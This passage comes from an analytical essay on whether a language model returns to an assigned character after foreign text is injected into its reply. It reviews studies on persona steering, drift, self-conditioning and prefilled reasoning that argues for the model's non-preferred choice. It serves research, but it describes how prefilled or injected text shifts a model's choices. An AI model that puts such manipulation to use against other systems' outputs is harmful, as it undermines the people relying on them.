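Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler with five slot machines who imitates an expert that plays the best machine 60% of the time. They ran three games of twenty rounds in which the imitator conditioned on its own past choices, and three in which it treated them as interventions. In the first set, it visibly repeated itself and settled on the wrong machine in two of the three games. In the second, it explored more and found the best machine in all three. Six games are only enough to illustrate the difference.

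A language model that writes part of a text is in the same position, because it conditions on all earlier tokens, including its own, as if they came from an author who had information the model lacks. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its next prediction is conditioned on text that names Maxwell as the author, so its later output may reinforce the guess. They add that an agent's actions are also evidence about which agent is acting.

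In the fixed-speaker interview, the keeper and the salesman are equally probable after ten injected tokens. If the model then samples five more tokens of sales talk, the salesman moves 10 nats ahead, although nobody has given the model new information. A few dry remarks would favour the keeper instead. The model's own output can shift it towards either character, and a few random draws may decide which, although the average over many continuations is more constrained.

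A predictor makes a mistake if it treats its own words as evidence about a prize in a box. This is less clearly a mistake for an invented character, because no fact outside the text settles who is speaking. If the text has become a salesman's pitch, then the speaker is a salesman. A predictor that treated its own words as interventions would stay at even odds between the two men until the interviewer said something, and it might waver between them within a single answer. Conditioning on its own words lets it settle on one.

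If a model applied the intervention rule to everything in the keeper's turn, the slogan would give it no evidence of who is speaking, and it would return to the keeper after an injection of any length without needing a goal of staying in character. But the keeper's earlier answers would give it no evidence either, so it would have to identify him from the interviewer's questions alone.

Training can move a model towards this rule. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on records of experts opening a padlock with a 15-bit code. Ten bits were the same in every game, so the model could learn them, but the other five changed from game to game and only the experts knew them. The experts' moves opened the lock, and the model learned to expect that its own guesses would too. Further training on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures, reduced a measure of this delusion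 from 1.39 to 0.18, while its accuracy stayed at about 17%. Chatbots also train on their own outputs, so they may treat their own words as weaker evidence than a pure text predictor would, but the padlock experiment doesn't show how much weaker.

Large models do show a related effect in long tasks, called *self-conditioning*, in which a model that sees its own earlier errors tends to make more of them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the model Gemma3 12B kept going longer when its context held only the most recent turns, which limited its exposure to past mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises work on another family of models, in which larger size didn't remove self-conditioning but reasoning before each answer did. These results fit a predictor that takes mistakes as evidence of a careless author, but they also fit one that simply copies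 patterns from its context.

A single inserted sentence can sometimes change a model's choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers cut off a model's reasoning about a move on a grid, added a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct, and made it choose immediately. The model switched in every case where it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or above. Stronger prior evidence made the model more likely to keep its first choice, as we would expect if log odds add. But to overturn a probability of 0.95, the sentence had to provide at least 2.9 nats of evidence. An explicit conclusion in the model's own reasoning is much stronger evidence about what comes next than a few words in the wrong style. Because the model had to choose immediately, the test doesn't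 show whether it would have returned to its first choice with further reasoning.

### Comparing the variants

A real model may combine all these kinds of inference, but some experiments can separate them. One compares five injected tokens in a single block with the same five scattered through the interview, one every 80 tokens. With a fixed speaker and independent tokens, the keeper loses 10 nats either way. If the speaker can change, the block makes the salesman far more likely than the keeper, but with scattered tokens the keeper's probability never falls below about 78%, because it recovers between them. If the words may come from a foreign source, the keeper loses only 4.6 nats to the block but 9.7 to the scattered tokens, because a single odd word is too short to stand out as foreign. A keeper who tends to finish any slogan he starts would also lose more to scattered tokens, so that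 result alone wouldn't show that the model had inferred a foreign source.

| Variant | Longer context | Longer injection | Position of the injection | Disavowal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed character | Raises the break-even length in proportion | Costs 2 nats per token; break-even at ten tokens | Makes no difference to the total | Possible, as the keeper's comment on his own lapse |
| Changing character | Hardly helps after about 150 tokens | Break-even at two tokens | Recent injections count most; scattered tokens do little | Unlikely, since the new speaker means what he says |
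| Foreign source | Makes both return and disavowal more likely | One span costs at most about 4.6 nats if the source matches it well | Scattered tokens cost more than a block | More likely after longer or stranger injections |
| Own words count as evidence (can be added to any variant above) | Helps by keeping the odds away from even | Near break-even, some runs settle on the keeper and others on the salesman | Matters most when the model writes a long passage before anyone else speaks | Less likely once the model has continued the pitch |
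| Own words count as interventions | Helps only through the interviewer's words | Doesn't change who is speaking | Sales talk counts only in the interviewer's turn | Possible, as a comment on an odd last line |

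## How often should the character return, averaged over many continuations?

With a fixed speaker, the probability that the keeper was speaking was 88% after nine injected tokens and 50% after ten. This probability is also how often he should return. If it is 60% after an injection, a predictor that follows Bayes' rule exactly and samples from its own predictions will return to him in 60% of continuations, however long they run. The inference account is vague about how fast he returns and what he says when he does, so this limit is its most precise constraint.

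### Why the average can't climb

The weighted average that predicts the next token also predicts everything after it:

P(continuation | text) = P(A | text) × P(continuation | text, A) + P(B | text) × P(continuation | text, B)

Sampling from this distribution token by token gives the same results as picking a speaker at random when the injection ends, using the posterior probabilities, and letting him write the rest. If the keeper (A) has a posterior probability of 0.6, he writes 60% of the continuations on average. The later text can't raise that share, because the model generates all of it and receives no new information from outside.

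The same is true of each single token. To get the keeper's expected probability after the next token x, we weight each possible posterior by the chance of the token that leads to it:

Σ P(x | text) × P(A | text, x) = Σ P(A and x | text) = P(A | text)

Statisticians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a *martingale*, so this is the *martingale property* of the posterior.

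Suppose the next remark is either dry (marker a) or cheerful (marker b). The keeper makes a dry remark with probability 0.8 and the salesman with probability 0.2. If the model assigns probability 0.6 to the keeper and 0.4 to the salesman, it writes a dry remark with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

| Next remark | Chance | Keeper's new posterior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (a) | 0.56 | 0.857 | 0.48 |
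| Cheerful (b) | 0.44 | 0.273 | 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.60 |

After a second remark, the keeper's probability is 0.96 in 40% of runs, back at 0.60 in 32%, and 0.086 in 28%. The average is still 0.60. The runs keep diverging until about 60% have settled on the keeper and 40% on the salesman.

The constraint applies only to the average probability. The probability in the median run rises from 0.60 to nearly one, because most runs settle on the keeper. The average log odds also rise, from 0.41 to 0.57 nats after the first remark. An experimenter who reported either of these measures would find a recovery that doesn't appear in the average probability.

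The share of continuations that *sound* like the keeper can also climb at first. Just after the injection he may still be finishing the slogan, so hardly any continuation sounds like him. As these digressions end, the share rises towards 60% and levels off there. The posterior just after the injection is therefore a ceiling on recovery, and testing this requires an estimate of that posterior that doesn't come from counting returns. Marker words can provide one. If the model gives a dry remark a probability of 0.56, and the probability would be 0.8 for the keeper and 0.2 for the other man, the keeper's posterior probability must be (0.56 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6. The markers have to be words whose probability doesn't depend on whether the slogan is finished.

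The ceiling also depends on who writes the interviewer's lines. If the experimenter scripts them, they add evidence the model didn't generate. A 40-token question that favors the keeper by 0.05 nats per token would raise his probability from 60% to 92%. The model should write both sides of the interview, or the questions should suit both men equally well.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use the same reasoning to find out what a network has inferred. They trained small transformers on sequences from known random processes, let each one continue a prompt many times, and worked out which process each completed sequence seemed to come from. For a prompt with 5 ones among 32 binary digits, the frequencies of ones in the completed sequences closely matched the exact Bayesian posterior. But when they gave a network trained on regression problems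 an unfamiliar kind of prompt, its continuations matched neither of the two posteriors they had calculated. The same could happen with injected text, which is also unfamiliar. They also say it is not known whether the method carries over to large language models.

### Sampling temperature

Experimenters often adjust a model's predicted probabilities before sampling. They choose a *temperature*, T, raise each token's probability to the power 1/T, and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the tokens that were already most likely.

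At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of the two remarks, 0.56 and 0.44, become 0.618 and 0.382. The posteriors after each remark are still 0.857 and 0.273, because temperature doesn't change what the model infers from the text. The keeper's average probability therefore rises from 0.60 to about 0.634 after one remark. If the remarks continue in this way, he returns in about 65% of runs. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the more likely token, so every remark is dry and he returns in every run. Lowering the temperature has these effects without any goal, and it makes his return less likely when his probability starts below one half. If he started at 40%, he would return in only 35% of runs at a temperature of 0.5 and in none at zero.

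Low temperature doesn't always help the likelier character, though, because it acts on individual tokens. Suppose the keeper has a 60% chance of answering and ten equally likely ways to begin, while the salesman always begins with "Amazing". The model then gives "Amazing" a probability of 40% and each of the keeper's openings 6%. At a temperature of 0.5, the keeper's share falls to 18%, and at zero the model always picks the salesman. So low temperature favours characters who tend to begin the same way. A chatbot's default assistant, with its stock openings, may well be one of them.

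Recovery above the ceiling is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter samples at a temperature of 1 and doesn't cut off unlikely tokens.

### Returning to a default

The martingale property of the posterior also depends on the speaker staying the same. If one character can replace another, each character's average probability moves towards its long-run share. Suppose that at every token the default assistant has a 0.001 chance of being replaced by another character, and any other character has a 0.009 chance of being replaced by the assistant. The assistant's long-run share is 0.009 / (0.001 + 0.009), or 90%. If an injection leaves the assistant's probability at 60%, the average will be 79% after 100 tokens and 86% after 200.

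A lighthouse keeper invented for the experiment lacks this advantage, because when the text switches to another character, that character is unlikely to be another laconic lighthouse keeper. If he never came back after a change, the same 0.001 chance of leaving at each token would reduce his average from 60% to 54% after 100 tokens and 22% after 1,000. A climb back to an arbitrary character set by the context therefore needs more explanation than a climb back to the default assistant, which needs little. Interruptions are an exception, because if interrupted speakers in the training text usually resume, the model can learn to expect the keeper to resume too.

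One version of the constraint still holds when speakers change. Just after the injection, an exact predictor already gives the assistant an 86% chance of being the speaker 200 tokens later. That forecast can't rise on average as the text continues, although the chance that the assistant is the current speaker does rise.

Models often drift towards their default in long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises several earlier studies. One found significant drift from the instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and in another, models eventually returned to their default response patterns. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash with instructions to be sarcastic, with instructions to be cold, and with no persona. They replayed the same 100 scripts, each with 100 user turns,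 to every model under each condition, and report regression towards the default style in the resulting 90,000 replies.

Replaying fixed scripts makes the conditions easy to compare, but it also gives the models evidence about the character. The user's lines were written in advance, so the user never takes offence at a sarcastic reply. In ordinary text, a user who stays this calm is probably talking to somebody polite. The sampling temperature of 0.7 may also have favoured the default. The drift could therefore come from inference and sampling, without any pull towards the default.

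Conversations don't always end up at the default character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the view that, without a human partner, a model's character converges to the mode that training reinforced most. But *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran 100 conversations on each of several kinds of topic, with GPT-5 playing the user, and tracked how assistant-like the models' internal activations were. The models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing, and moved well away from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that the assistant persona also drifted in long coding sessions, in some of the 23 models it tested. Those models were continuing a transcript that Claude had generated, so they may partly have picked up its manner. If we describe these results as switching between characters, the switching rates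 depend on the conversation. An experimenter would therefore have to measure the default character's long-run share in the same kind of text before using it to explain a recovery.

### Repetition and attractor cycles

Text can also move in one direction because models tend to repeat and reinforce patterns. If a pattern is easy to enter and hard to leave, more and more runs will end up in it, whether or not the context made it likely at first.

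Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The wording settled into alternation between two similar versions, even though a sentence has a huge number of possible paraphrases. On a score that equals 1 when every paraphrase is identical to the one two rounds earlier, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 for English sentences. As the rounds went on, each paraphrase became easier to predict from the one before, and the model's alternatives became more alike.

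The cycles were hard to break. They persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts or alternated between four models. They also persisted at higher temperatures, until the text became nonsense. In one test, the researchers changed 5% of the text after every round, which resembles a repeated injection. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73. Random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. When the model also had to avoid the previous paraphrase, it moved to a cycle of three versions.

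This is an attractor in the same sense as the bottom of the marble's bowl. Nobody would say that a model asked for a new wording has the goal of producing the wording from two rounds ago. But the parallel with the keeper is loose, because each round was a separate request that usually included only the latest version, so there was no long context to keep a character stable. The score also compares each text with the one two rounds before, so it doesn't show that an edited text returned to the version it would have reached without the edits.

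Wang and colleagues' sampling method also contributed to the cycles. They used a temperature of 0.6, generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one, which pushes the text towards high-probability wordings. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycles. So a habit of the keeper's, such as answering "Fog, mostly", could spread through the later text because it is easy to copy, and this would raise his recovery rate. A catchy slogan could do the same for the salesman.

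### Do language models keep the average constant?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property on data far simpler than interviews. Their example is a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have reported their results, and a company asks a language model to invent the other 50 patients' results one by one. Because the invented results come from the model itself, they contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change its prediction for any later patient.

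This version of the property concerns predictions of the next data point and assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. Order does matter in an interview, so the test doesn't apply directly. The martingale property of the keeper's posterior doesn't need that assumption, only a fixed speaker and exact updating. Still, a model that can't keep its average prediction constant for coin flips is unlikely to do so for characters.

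Falck and colleagues gave models lists of results from biased coins, random numbers from a bell curve, and short statements about patients' symptoms and diseases. They had each model continue a list many times and checked whether the average of the generated values stayed the same along the continuation, and whether the relation between a value and the values that follow it also stayed the same. For comparison, they ran the same checks on an exact Bayesian predictor.

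With 50 coin flips in the prompt, continuations of 25 flips mostly passed, but GPT-4's failed. Continuations of 100 flips failed more often. On the bell-curve data, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of GPT-3 clearly failed, and only GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the symptoms. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. They also pointed out that small failures accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps.

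These models are now several generations old, but later ones have drifted too. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two models each from the DeepSeek and Llama 4 families expressed as they reasoned about forecasts, contested moral and political questions, and submitted papers. Another model scored each opinion between 0 and 1. If the updates followed Bayes' rule, nobody could predict a change of opinion from the opinion itself. In 51 of the 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, opinions with higher initial scores tended to have more positive changes in score. On the contested questions, the average effect was 0.103 per reasoning step, so an opinion 0.1 higher at the start would change by about 0.01 more.

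If a character's probability behaved in the same way around a neutral point of 50%, the keeper's probability would rise from 60% to 77% after ten steps, and so would a salesman's if it started at 60%. A general tendency to become more certain could therefore be mistaken for a preference for the keeper. These numbers are hypothetical, and opinions about forecasts may not behave like inferences about a speaker.

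The closest recent test is by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, so that each answer followed the model's own earlier ones. They read the probability of every option directly from the network. In their detailed example, from Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers the model had given separately removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Transformers trained specifically for Bayesian prediction seem to behave similarly; *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) found that they violate the property slightly in the first few steps and are then stable.

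For recovery experiments, it matters whether early drift comes from a new kind of task or from any new turn in the text. The keeper's interview gives the model 400 tokens of context, so it may resemble the lists that started with five answers. But the injection is itself a new turn in the text, and experimenters most want to measure the steps just after it.

### What an approximate predictor can still tell us

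A failed martingale test rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but the predictions may still be close to it. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that we should measure how much accuracy a model loses by deviating from Bayes' rule. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 random symbols and compared their predictions of the next symbol with the exact answer, after a small adjustment to avoid probabilities near zero. The models lost only 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction (a bit is about 0.69 nats).

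This fits the ordinary inference account, because an approximate predictor will still return to a keeper at 99.995% in nearly every run. The ceiling is easier to break. In the example with dry and cheerful remarks, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raised the keeper's average from 60% to 63.4% in one step. By the same measure, this distortion is only 0.010 bits, less than the smallest loss that Chlon and colleagues report. Predictions can therefore be almost as accurate as exact ones and still favour one character at every step. Errors that favoured the keeper at one token and the salesman at the next would largely cancel out.

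An experimenter can't conclude much from a recovery rate somewhat above the posterior without knowing how much the average drifts anyway. To measure that drift, the experimenter could write an ambiguous interview, with no injection, that also leaves the keeper at 60%. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for networks that choose between actions, which is to generate many independent continuations from the same context and test whether the average change in each action's probability is zero. Applying this to the ambiguous interview would give a baseline. If the keeper's average rises to 66% in both the ambiguous and the injected interviews, the model has a general bias unrelated to the injection. If it rises to 66% in the ambiguous interview and 90% in the injected one, general drift can't account for the difference. Anyone defending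 the inference account would then need another explanation, such as that the model treats the slogan as an interruption after which the keeper is likely to resume.

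## Do language models weigh context as the account says?

A model that fails the martingale tests would still return to character roughly as the account predicts if it added up the evidence in its context roughly correctly. Bigelow and colleagues measured how real models add up that evidence when they take on a persona.

The researchers chose five personas that a chatbot rarely adopts on its own: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona comes with 1,000 questions asking whether the speaker would make a particular statement. The persona would answer yes to half and no to the rest, so a model can't pass by agreeing with everything. The researchers put between 0 and 128 of these questions, with the persona's answers, into the context of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then asked a new question and read the probability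 of the persona's answer directly from the network, averaging over 100 random selections for each number of examples. The first examples changed the probability little, but it then rose steeply and levelled off near one.

The same experiment used *activation steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a network's internal activations while it runs. The direction was the average difference between the activations after the persona's answer and those after the opposite answer. Adding it made the persona's answers more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely.

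### The fitted law

One formula describes both effects:

log odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The researchers fitted the other four numbers to the data. The term b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, so it serves as the prior, and it is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts. The term a·m shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the context, so Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change of prior. The last term is the evidence from the examples. The first example adds γ nats, and α sets how quickly the contribution of later examples shrinks. If α were zero, every example would add γ nats, as in the lighthouse calculation.

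The exponent comes from earlier findings about language models given long lists of similar examples. A model's surprisal on the n-th example, above some minimum, shrinks roughly as A/n^α. The sum of this excess over the first N examples is approximately γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α).

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1.5 and α is 0.5 (invented values). Without steering, the log odds are −6 + 1.5√N. The persona's probability is 18% after nine examples, 50% after 16 and 82% after 25. The first example adds 1.5 nats and the hundredth only 0.075. Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover point, at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

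N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Steering that adds 3 nats moves this point from 16 examples to 4, and steering that subtracts 3 nats moves it to 36.

For each persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths. On held-out data, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and measured crossover points at 0.97. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B also followed the law, but it took on the personas after only a few examples. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards 50%, even after long contexts.

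These figures support the claim that prior and evidence add in log odds, since the crossover moves with steering much as the formula predicts. They are weaker evidence for the exponent, because almost any S-shaped curve from near zero to near one would correlate well with the data. The researchers held out three neighbouring steering strengths at a time but never held out context lengths, so they didn't test whether the law extends to contexts longer than those it was fitted on. The law describes averages over many contexts, which it fits better than the raw data, so a single interview may behave less regularly.

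### What a longer history is worth

The lighthouse calculation assumed that an interview twice as long withstands twice the injection. Suppose instead that α is 0.5, that N counts tokens, and that 400 tokens still give the keeper 20 nats. An interview of 1,600 tokens then gives him 40 nats instead of 80. If each injected token lowers his total by 2 nats, the break-even injection rises from 10 tokens to 20, instead of to 40. A long history therefore protects a character less than it would if evidence simply added up.

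That conclusion assumes that the injected words keep their full weight, which depends on why later examples add less. The keeper's twentieth terse answer may add little because the first nineteen made it easy to predict. Sales talk is then new information and should count in full. But in the derivation that Bigelow and colleagues give, the discount multiplies the net evidence, so contrary examples shrink by the same factor as the rest. A third possibility is that each token loses weight according to its place in the text, in which case late contrary words lose the most. If an injected token is always 40 times as strong as an ordinary token in the same place, the break-even lengths are:

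| How the discount works | After 400 tokens | After 1,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 10 | 40 |
| Only the keeper's evidence shrinks | 10 | 20 |
| The net evidence shrinks | 10 | 40 |
| Each token shrinks according to its place | 20 | 81 |

The persona experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, because every example fit the persona and no contrary text appeared later in the context. A simple extension would follow 100 Machiavellian answers with a growing number of opposite ones, to find how many it takes for the model's own answers to switch.

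Research on how models work internally offers one possible reason for the diminishing returns. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences from examples, such as "foo" for a pleasant event and "bar" for an unpleasant one. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens, find examples similar to the new sentence and copy their labels. Each head gives the matching examples a roughly fixed total of attention, so each example gets less as more are added. If contrary examples also drew on that total, their share of the context would matter more than their number, and the break-even injection would grow in proportion to the context. But the prompts in this study had at most twelve examples, and a label is much simpler than a character.

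### Sudden shifts between hypotheses

Before the persona experiments, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave GPT-3.5 models coin flips that repeated a pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The models continued short sequences with random-looking flips, but switched sharply to repeating the pattern once the sequence was long enough. GPT-3.5's judgement of whether a sequence was random changed just as sharply, from highly confident that it was to highly confident that it wasn't. The researchers took this as evidence of *model selection*, in which the network predicts from the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them.

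Selection would change the recovery rate. In the earlier example, the keeper has a probability of 60% and makes dry remarks 80% of the time, while the salesman makes them 20% of the time. A model that always writes as the more probable man begins as the keeper, and most of its remarks then raise the keeper's probability further. It returns to him in 80% of runs instead of 60%, but if he had started at 40%, it would return to him in only 20%. So selection can raise the recovery rate above the posterior probability without any goal, much as a low sampling temperature can.

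A sharp switch is weak evidence of selection, though. Each flip that fits a fixed pattern is twice as probable under the pattern as under a fair coin, so ten flips multiply the odds by about a thousand. A model that averaged the two hypotheses could raise its weight on the pattern from 3% to 97% within those ten flips. The persona study fits its steep curves with a weighted average. A better test would use a context that leaves the keeper's probability at 60%. The next remark should then be dry with a probability of 0.56 if the model averages and 0.8 if it selects.

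### Does recent evidence count for more?

An injection is usually the last thing in the context, so its effect also depends on whether models favour recent text. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave models 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. The models adjusted to the change faster than a predictor that gives all flips equal weight. They more closely matched a predictor that reduces the weight of all earlier flips by a small fixed percentage with each new flip.

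In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) found the same with a die whose favoured face changed halfway and with random numbers whose average moved from 2 to −2. The fitted factor was below one for both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The instruction-tuned versions, the kind chatbots use, discounted older evidence faster.

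If old evidence about the keeper lost 1% of its weight with every token, he could never be more than 5 nats ahead, however long the interview. "Amazing views, book today" would put the salesman ahead by about 170 to 1, and the two men would be equally likely again after about 70 tokens of ordinary interview text. This is close to the result for a speaker who has a 0.001 chance of changing at every token, so the forgetting may reflect an expectation of change. Every test sequence contained a change, so the tests don't show whether the models would forget as fast in a text with no sign of one.

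Other evidence points the opposite way. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), a study of how models use a supplied text to answer questions, reports that they drew less on the later parts of the text than on the earlier ones, even when it had only 50 short sentences. Shuffling the sentences for 450 questions changed the pattern by only about 5%, so the pattern seems to depend more on position than on content. Choosing facts for an answer is a different task from working out who is speaking, but the result counts against a general rule that models give more weight to recent text.

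Both tendencies may exist in the same network. Gao and Gao found about two dozen attention heads that push against whichever label appeared last. Without those heads, the model leaned towards the most recent label. The weight given to a late injection could therefore vary with the task and the model, so experimenters would have to measure it directly for characters.

### Assigned characters that fade

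Gupta and colleagues also found that actual flips changed the models' predictions more than a statement of the coin's bias did. A character known only from a description may likewise influence a model less than one who has already been talking for a while. Chatbots usually get their characters from a description in a *system prompt*, which comes before the conversation.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used such prompts to assign eight fictional characters to seven models. The characters included the vampire Lestat, the boastful hunter Gaston and the computer HAL 9000. Each dialogue ran for 102 rounds. In one type of dialogue, an interviewer asked about the character's childhood, hopes and favourite books. The other type used questions from real chatbot users, such as requests for a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon.

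Another model scored how well each reply fitted the character's background and style and whether it stayed in character. All three scores fell over the dialogue, and fell further with the practical questions. The characters' personality test results moved towards those of the same model with no character assigned. The researchers also counted the word patterns that at first distinguished the characters' answers from the model's ordinary ones, and found 41% fewer by the last round. The dialogues fitted comfortably within the models' context windows, so the character descriptions were still available to the models.

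Sub-linear growth can't explain this. Each in-character reply would add less evidence than the one before, but the total should still rise, so Gaston should be at least as secure after a hundred boastful replies as after one. Something must have counted as evidence against him or weakened the evidence for him.

In the practical dialogues, the context accounted for much of this. People often ask chatbots for recipes and travel plans, but rarely ask a French hunter. Some of the questions, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", practically presuppose an AI. Gaston also has little chance to sound like himself in a reply about shortbread. If the description gave him a 10-nat lead and each round reduced it by a net 0.1 nats, the lead would be gone after 100 rounds, and an accurate predictor would also lose the character.

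The interviews are harder to explain this way. The interviewer welcomed the characters by name and asked about their lives, but the characters still faded, though more slowly. Answers to questions about a character's own story got worse by about the same amount in both kinds of dialogue. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that as the conversation grows, the description has less effect and the model's strong prior habits take over. If the speaker is fixed, that would be a failure to weigh the context correctly, because an early description is still just as good evidence after 100 rounds.

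But the interviewer's questions were scripted and the sampling temperature was zero. Both can favour the default character, as in the experiment by Reani and colleagues. Larger models showed less fading, which could be because they weigh evidence better or because they follow instructions better.

Repeating the description word for word after 100 rounds would help distinguish these explanations. A second copy adds almost nothing for a predictor that still gives the first copy its full weight. If the repetition restored Gaston completely, the model had probably stopped giving the first description its full weight. The test isn't perfect, because repeating an instruction is also evidence that it still applies.

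### When the assistant moves away

A default character can also give way to the context. In *The Assistant Axis*, conversations about therapy and philosophy moved Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B away from the assistant character, whichever of three other models played the user. The experiments measured this drift along a direction in each model's activations, calculated by subtracting its average activations when playing other roles from its average activations as itself.

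Here the user often asked for the change. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the assistant character. Requests that moved them away from it included demands to describe inner experience, such as "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out". A user who writes like this wants a poet or a mystic, and in ordinary text the next speaker would probably be one. In terms of the fitted law, training gives the assistant a large prior advantage, which enough evidence can overcome. The researchers conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant.

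They could also predict much of a reply's position along the direction from the content of the latest user message alone (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but hardly any of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). They concluded that a model's position depends most on the latest message and less on where it was before. If so, this would fit rapid forgetting much better than an account in which a long history holds a character in place.

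However, the latest message also shows what the whole conversation is about, because messages in a coding session resemble one another, as do messages in a conversation about machine consciousness. The regression could therefore succeed by using the topic, even if every earlier turn counted equally. Changes between replies would also be hard to predict, because the topic stays much the same from one message to the next. Position along the direction may also reflect the local state more than the speaker, since an assistant may write very differently when comforting a grieving user than when fixing code.

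To test how much the history matters, an experimenter could ask a model the same coding question after ten turns of philosophy and after ten turns of programming. If the replies were equally assistant-like, the earlier turns would have had little influence. If the reply after the philosophy still sounded like a mystic, the history would be keeping the model in character, this time a character that the conversation had created.

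## What do models do when foreign text or a disturbance enters their own reply?

In the persona experiments, researchers filled a model's context with evidence for a character and observed the result, but didn't interrupt the character in the middle of a reply. Two studies from 2026 are closer to the lighthouse interview. In one, researchers gave a model the beginning of an answer that argued against its usual opinion. In the other, they continuously pushed a model's activations towards an unrelated subject while it wrote.

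### Words that argue for the wrong choice

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for opinions that a model holds steadily but that its training was unlikely to have targeted. They used harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, because a model that breaks off from a text about seizing power may only be refusing to write harmful content. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and removing near-duplicates left 1,527. Each question had seven rewordings that pressed for a definite choice, and it counted for a model only if the model picked the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 met this standard on 652 questions, and seven other models each met it on between 346 and 673.

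Even this filter lets through some preferences that aren't very firm. A model that picks indie games 90% of the time will give seven matching answers in 48% of attempts (0.9⁷).

The researchers then inserted text favouring the other option in one of three forms: the start of the model's reasoning, cut off mid-sentence; the first 25 or so words of the answer; or a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for one final choice. For Opus, the reasoning appeared in a visible block at the top of the reply. In control runs, the inserted text favoured the option the model already preferred.

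The researchers counted a reply as a *reversion* if its final position differed from that of the inserted text, even if the reply only hedged. After each reply, they asked the model whether all the words in it were its own, and the model had to answer without reasoning first.

When the researchers altered its reasoning, Opus 4.5 reverted in 48.6% of runs. It recognised that some of the text wasn't its own in about 35% of them, and it never made this claim about replies without inserted text. Recognition and reversion often came apart:

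| Place of the inserted text | Recognised | Recognised, but kept the inserted choice | Reverted without recognising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Across all the models, places and directions, the rate of recognition had almost no correlation with the rate of reversion (r = 0.08).

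The two responses depend on different cues. In every model, the odds of ending up against the inserted text were much higher when it opposed the model's preference than when it agreed with it. The odds ratio was 6.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 32.4 for Opus 4.5, and in between for the other six. So the models weren't just contradicting whatever text was inserted.

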